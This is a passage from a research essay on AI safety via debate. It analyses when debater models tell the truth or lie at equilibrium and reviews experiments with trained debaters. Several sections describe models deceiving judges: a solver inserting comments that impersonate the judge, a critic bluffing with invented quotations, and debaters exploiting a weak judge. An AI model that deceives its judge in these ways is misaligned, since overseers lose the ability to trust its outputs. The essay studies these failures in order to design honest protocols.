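squared distance:   0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²     smallest at r = 0.7
```

The plain distance rewards a debater for claiming certainty, while the squared distance rewards it for reporting 70 percent. The squared distance works only if the debater can't influence the judge's conclusion. If it can, it may do better to report an extreme number and argue the judge toward it.

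A protocol can still use randomness after a debater has stated a probability. In doubly-efficient debate, the joint random draws conceal nothing because Alice's probability is already in the transcript.

### Whether a judge can discount for lies

The best argument for tolerating a mixed equilibrium is that a judge who knows the probabilities can correct for them. An optimal player loses nothing by announcing these probabilities, so Alice could publish that, in the one-card game, she asserts a claim one time in three when it is false. Everyone would then understand a confident assertion to mean "75 percent likely", and it would mislead nobody who took this into account.

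In the speaking-order game, Bob tells the truth three times in four and Alice only once in four. With the correction, a user who always adopts Bob's answer is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a user who adopts the winning answer. When the debaters disagree, Bob is right 90 percent of the time. When they agree, their answer is as likely to be false as true, assuming that each answer was equally likely to begin with. The judge has to keep scoring the debates as before, because automatically rewarding Bob's answers would change both debaters' incentives.

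In the five-feature debate, knowing how the debaters play removes the error. They answer ¼ only when all five features are present, so an informed user could read ¼ as a definite yes.

But a user usually sees one answer and doesn't know how the debaters arrived at it. To correct for lies, the user needs the rate of lying for that question, which depends on how persuasive each answer is. If the two payoffs in the example were swapped, so that defending a lie was the better option for the last speaker, Bob would tell the truth only a quarter of the time, and a user who followed him would be wrong in three cases out of four. A designer could estimate the rates from questions with known answers, but they may differ on the questions people need debate for.

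Alice knows whether the claim is true, but even after a perfect correction, the user can be only 75 percent confident in it. If acting on a false claim harms the user ten times as much as acting on a true one helps, the user should act only on claims that are more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, likely to be true. None of Alice's assertions reaches that level, so her lies make her true assertions useless as well. Tolerance is therefore most reasonable for low-stakes, repeated decisions where someone can measure the error rate, and least reasonable for a single decision with a large downside.

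### When the rules assign a false side

Designers can avoid randomized answers by assigning each debater a side. On a yes-or-no question, Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no. Neither chooses an answer, so neither can randomize it, but one of them has to defend a falsehood in every debate.

When the rules assign the debaters' answers, we can usefully ask whether the side with the true answer wins, but not whether the debaters give true answers at equilibrium. A debate with assigned sides can meet the standard of true outcomes, or of small average error, even though half of the opening answers are false.

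The assigned answers needn't be lies either. If everyone knows that the rules chose the sides, Bob isn't claiming to believe his "no", just as an actor isn't claiming to believe his lines. This excuse covers only the position he has to defend. If he invents a study to support it, he is lying, because the judge has every reason to take his claim about the study at face value. Honest support can therefore apply to the argumentation phase, where Bob could be required to argue for the false answer using only true statements. Feature debate shows that he might still win.

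Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) argues that ordinary debate always has a dishonest player because it is zero-sum. In the equilibrium he describes, the first player gives the best answer and the second finds a plausible lie. Zero-sum scoring alone doesn't require a dishonest player, since the 2018 rules allow both debaters to give the same answer and tie. The argument does apply when the rules require the second debater to disagree with a correct answer.

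Demski points out a practical problem with debate in which one player is supposed to be dishonest. If researchers had a tool that could detect when a network was reasoning about how to deceive the judge, they would want to penalize that reasoning in training, but the penalty could stall this form of debate.

His alternative lets a debater concede. After each turn, if the speaker has given an apparently decisive rebuttal, the judge gives the speaker 1 point and takes 2 points from the opponent. Conceding scores 0. Suppose Alice has just said something true, and her opponent will be caught with probability *r* if he offers a false rebuttal. The rebuttal would earn him 1 − 2*r* points on average, so he should concede whenever *r* is above ½.

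The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might end before Alice can respond. If it ends with probability 0.1 after each turn and she always exposes false rebuttals when she gets the chance, *r* is 0.9, and a false rebuttal earns −0.8 on average. With a penalty of only 1 point, it would earn +0.1, and her opponent would always attack.

These scores are no longer zero-sum, and honesty is only one of the possible equilibria. If every argument, true or false, has a rebuttal that can fool the judge, a debater may concede to avoid further losses. According to the essay, Kovařík objected that non-zero-sum scoring can discourage debaters from exposing each other's flaws. Silence is also hard to interpret, because two honest debaters would stop arguing immediately, and so would two debaters afraid to challenge a lie. Demski later acknowledged that he had not given much of an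 argument for preferring non-zero-sum scores. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, whether or not the scores are zero-sum.

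## What experiments with debaters show

A debater that sometimes gives true answers and sometimes false ones may be playing a mixed strategy or just making mistakes. Experiments can distinguish the two because every move that an optimal strategy might play earns the same expected payoff against an optimal opponent.

### The equal-win-rate test

A test for mixing would have three steps.

1. Freeze both debaters after training and ask them the same question, in the same words, many times.
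2. Check that one debater, Alice, gives both true and false answers, and that she knows which are which.
3. Compare how often her true and false answers win against the same opponent, counting a tie as half a win.

In the earlier game where Alice knows she will speak last, true and false answers both earn her 0.15 on average against an optimal Bob, a win rate of 57.5 percent. If her true answers won more often than her false ones, she could win more by lying less, so her lies would be errors or a sign of incomplete training. If her false answers won more often, further training would tend to make her lie more.

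The result also depends on Bob's strategy. If Bob always told the truth, Alice's false answers would win 60 percent of the time and her true ones 50 percent, even if her own probabilities were exactly right.

Equal win rates don't show that Alice needs to lie, because a judge who ignored the answers would also produce them. To find out whether she does, a researcher could make her always answer truthfully and train a new Bob against her. In this game her win rate would fall to 50 percent, because Bob would learn to tell the truth every time.

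Researchers need to test each question separately, because a debater that always told the truth on half the questions and always lied on the rest would seem to mix evenly if they pooled the results. Testing one question takes many debates. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers and win rates near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference between the two win rates is about 4 percentage points. If Alice lied one time in ten, collecting 1,000 lies would take about 10,000 debates.

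None of the experiments below applies the whole test, although two of them come close.

### Where lies won in 2018

The 2018 pixel experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time, and a second judge that saw only four pixels was right 48.2 percent. In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

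The players did not learn between games. They chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search, which tried out 10,000 possible continuations per move and concentrated on the promising ones. The search could query the judge freely, so it approximated debaters who already knew all of the judge's weaknesses.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar can change its lie | Honest wins, liar fixes its lie in advance |
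|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

In the last column, the liar could still pick the best lie for each image. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and gave the liar the win if any of those lies succeeded.

The researchers assigned the sides even though they believed the best equilibrium was two honest debaters. They reasoned that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty must be the optimal strategy. Assigned sides are also useful in experiments with people, who may tell the truth out of habit whatever the incentives.

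The design shows where lies win, but not what debaters would do if they could choose their own digits. The payoff table for that choice has ten rows and ten columns, and the experiment measured only how the true digit did against the nine false ones. The successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s, such as calling a 4 a 9. If 9 beats 4 on some image, always saying 9 could be optimal, but there could also be a third digit that beats 9 and loses to 4, which would make a cycle like the one in the bridge example. Only debates between two false digits could show which is the case, and Irving and colleagues didn't report any.

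With six pixels and a fixed lie, the honest player won 90.4 percent of games when it spoke second and 87.4 percent when it spoke first, so speaking order seems to decide the winner on about three images in 100. On those images, whoever speaks last wins, with either the truth or the best lie. If debaters in those cases knew the order and could choose only between these two answers, each would have to choose at random with equal odds.

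Some of the lies probably succeeded because the rules let players reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player couldn't show that a digit wasn't an 8 by pointing to black pixels where an 8 would have white ones.

### What learning does to a mixture

Language-model debaters learn by small adjustments, and this kind of learning can circle a mixed equilibrium without reaching it. Matching pennies shows why. Let Even show heads with probability ½ + *x* and Odd with probability ½ + *y*, so that Even's expected payoff is 4*xy*. In simple gradient play, each player repeatedly shifts its probability in the direction that currently pays, by an amount that depends on a step size *s*:

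```
next x  =  x + 4sy
next y  =  y − 4sx

next (x² + y²)  =  (1 + 16s²) × (x² + y²)
```

The last line follows from the other two and means that the pair moves slightly further from the equilibrium at every step. With *s* = 0.025, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and each lap is about 37 percent wider than the one before. If Even starts at 60 percent heads and Odd at 50 percent, Even falls to about 38 percent after half a lap and rises to about 64 percent after a full lap. Smaller steps slow the widening, but the players still circle.

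Their average play can behave much better. A player's *regret* is the difference between what it earned and what the best single fixed plan would have earned against the same sequence of opposing moves. Suppose that after many rounds Even has averaged a payoff of *u* and each player's regret is at most *r* per round. Then

```
the best reply to Odd's average play earns Even at most      u + r
Even's average play earns him, against any reply, at least   u − r
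```

The value of the game lies between these two numbers, so each player's average play secures the value to within 2*r*. If regret per round shrinks toward zero, the average strategies approach optimal strategies even while the current strategies keep changing. Gradient play can reduce regret in this way if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

To use the average strategy, a developer would have to save many versions of the debater during training and pick one at random before each debate. The latest version alone is a single point on the circle. If Alice's rate of truth-telling swings between 20 and 80 percent during training, users of her latest version might get either extreme.

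Cycling can also make the equal-win-rate test misleading. Odd passes through 50 percent twice per cycle, and at those moments Even's heads and tails win equally often, however far Even himself is from 50 percent. Testing Alice against a pool of saved versions of Bob would guard against this coincidence.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debaters could cycle between honesty and lying. This cycle comes from debaters forgetting how to expose lies, not from the payoffs, so it could happen even when no optimal strategy includes lying. Keeping old, dishonest versions as practice opponents might prevent the forgetting, but it wouldn't remove any need for a mixed strategy that the payoffs create.

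*AI safety by debate via regret minimization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how to keep regret low when debaters have too many moves to list. The paper estimates that a 200,000-word dictionary allows about 2¹⁷⁰⁰ statements of 100 words. It models an AI as an *oracle* that can find the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Earlier results show that such an oracle isn't enough to keep regret low in a reasonable time unless something is added, and that adding random noise to the payoffs before the oracle chooses is sufficient.

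Their own algorithm uses a noisy oracle to control *internal regret*, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time it made that move. If both players use the algorithm, their record of joint play approximates a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over pairs of moves in which a player who learns only its own move has no reason to change it. In an exact correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player's own moves follow an optimal strategy.

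The approximate version is much weaker when there are so many moves. A player who picked uniformly at random among all *N* statements would make each one so rarely that replacing it could gain at most 1/*N* per round, so gibberish would have almost no internal regret. Internal regret is more useful when there are only two possible answers. It then measures what Alice would have gained by telling the truth whenever she lied, and by lying whenever she told the truth, which is close to the equal-win-rate test.

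The result holds for any payoffs, so it doesn't favor honesty. In a talk on the work, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) called the algorithm "not yet practical" and said an experimental study was still under way.

### Language models trained or selected by debate

Many experiments with language models can't show debaters mixing over answers because the experimenters assign the answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early success in training debaters, using questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Those debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) were told never to concede or abandon their side.

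*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) has each debater argue both sides and averages its win rates. This is a fair way to compare debaters, but it hides any advantage from arguing the true side. If the true side won 70 percent of debates between two equally skilled debaters, each debater would still average 50 percent.

#### A solver and a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the answering debater choose which answer to defend. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticizes her solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining share. A single network, a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learns both roles.

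When Alice trained with Bob, her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when she trained against the judge without him and 77.3 percent when she trained on the correct answers. The larger benefit of training with Bob was that her accuracy stayed near its peak. Without him, it fell as she learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob.

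Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with a correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. The sign of this measure is the sign of

```
(right answers accepted × wrong answers rejected)
  −  (wrong answers accepted × right answers rejected)
```

This measure is zero exactly when right and wrong answers win equally often, so it is close to a pooled version of the equal-win-rate test. It fell steadily when Alice trained alone, because the judge was becoming easier to fool, and held up much longer with Bob. A positive value would suggest that her wrong answers are errors. But hard problems could also make the measure positive if they produced both more wrong answers and more rejections of right ones, even with equal win rates on each problem.

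Another of their experiments gives better evidence about Alice's incentives. When they instructed her to give wrong answers, training restored her accuracy to about its usual peak. If wrong answers had won as often as right ones, she would have had no incentive to abandon them.

Bob did learn to mislead. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, he relied mainly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from Alice's solution. Unlike the bluffer in the one-card game, he had no reason to limit his bluffing, because he got almost no reward for conceding and being caught in a bluff left him no worse off than conceding.

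To look for cycles, Kenton and colleagues matched each saved version of one debater against versions of the other from 5 percent earlier and 5 percent later in the training run. Alice improved until about 40 percent of the way through and Bob until about 25 percent, and the researchers saw no clear cycling after that. In a cycle, each new version would keep beating the opponent it had just adapted to, so the lack of steady gains is some evidence against one. A slow cycle might change too little within 5 percent of training to notice, so matches between late and very early versions would be a stronger check.

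The stability also depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training.

#### Fifty solutions to one question

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, came closest to the sampling that the test requires. In 2026 it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, proof and puzzle questions, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model then gave the probability that each solution should win. The team imitated training by picking the highest-scoring of several solutions, without actually training the debaters.

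This selection indirectly tests whether right and wrong solutions to a question have the same spread of scores. If they did, picking the winners would leave accuracy unchanged. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so right solutions were winning more often. On the coding questions, it lowered accuracy without a critic, so wrong solutions were winning, and adding a critic removed this effect.

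These results are averages over questions, and Arcadia Alignment doesn't compare the scores of right and wrong solutions to each question. That comparison would complete the third step of the test. But even equal scores would not show equilibrium play, because Sonnet had not learned its answers by playing this game, so the variety in its solutions reflects ordinary sampling and mistakes. Writing the material for one question, including 20 rebuttals to each critique, cost about $500, so applying the test to a trained debater would be expensive but feasible.

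### A trial of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, where Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, has theoretical guarantees about equilibrium, so a training experiment could show whether debaters reach one. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried such an experiment with two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model with 1 billion parameters. The two copies debated claims about long reading passages, and larger models supplied the correct verdicts.

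Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Bob learned from the correct verdicts in every round, with a penalty equal to the squared error of his probabilities. Alice trained every fifth round using reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from her original behavior.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and his penalty fluctuated without a clear trend. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the measure of how far she had moved from her original behavior was almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and Bob gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level.

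Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses or to equilibria that convey no information. Their results support only the claim that the agents failed to learn. If Bob always says 50 percent, an Alice who knows whether a subclaim is true gains half a point by betting in the right direction. An Alice who kept losing to such a Bob had not found this strategy, so the pair was not at an equilibrium.

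The researchers blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and how gradient-based training works, and describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. But Alice received at most 20 updates over 100 rounds, and they list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among the limitations. The setup also differed from the theory, because Bob learned from correct verdicts on the subclaims instead of from the zero-sum payoffs. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether stronger debaters would be honest, or would play a mixed strategy, under this protocol.

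### Whether language models can randomize

Even if a debate required mixing, a language model might be unable to do it. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two options with stated probabilities, such as ¼ and ¾. When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always picked the more likely option. Four of the six did so every time the probabilities were unequal, and GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely option in only 6 of 960 replies.

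Showing the models their previous choices led them to fill quotas. When told to choose evenly, Gemma 4 picked each option exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Fair coin flips would split evenly in only about 12 of 48 sequences, and an opponent who noticed the pattern could predict the last choice every time.

Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies in which one player wins a larger prize if both choose a particular side. In equilibrium, the larger prize shouldn't change how often that player chooses that side, because each player's probabilities depend only on the opponent's prizes. But with the largest prize, the models chose it at least 95 percent of the time instead of half the time. People did much the same in an earlier experiment.

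Many of the models worked out the equilibrium but then reasoned their way to a single choice instead of randomizing. One wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same gap between finding the right strategy and carrying it out.

Some results looked like mixing until Foster separated the prompts. When the two options were equally attractive, Gemma 4 chose each one half the time overall, but only because it always picked the option listed first and Foster had varied the order. A debater's apparent mixture of truth and lies could likewise come from the wording of questions.

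These models had not been trained on the game, so the results don't show what debate training would produce. Reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities directly, so the model doesn't have to decide to randomize. But debaters usually reason before they answer, and reasoning made the choices in Foster's experiments more predictable.

With a random number generator, models followed stated probabilities much more closely, and their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, however, the models could decline to use it. Gemma 4 used it in only 7 percent of the games with a larger prize, and four of the six models remained exploitable. If a protocol depends on a fair draw, such as Bob's choice of which subclaim to inspect, it should therefore make the draw itself instead of asking the debater to be unpredictable.
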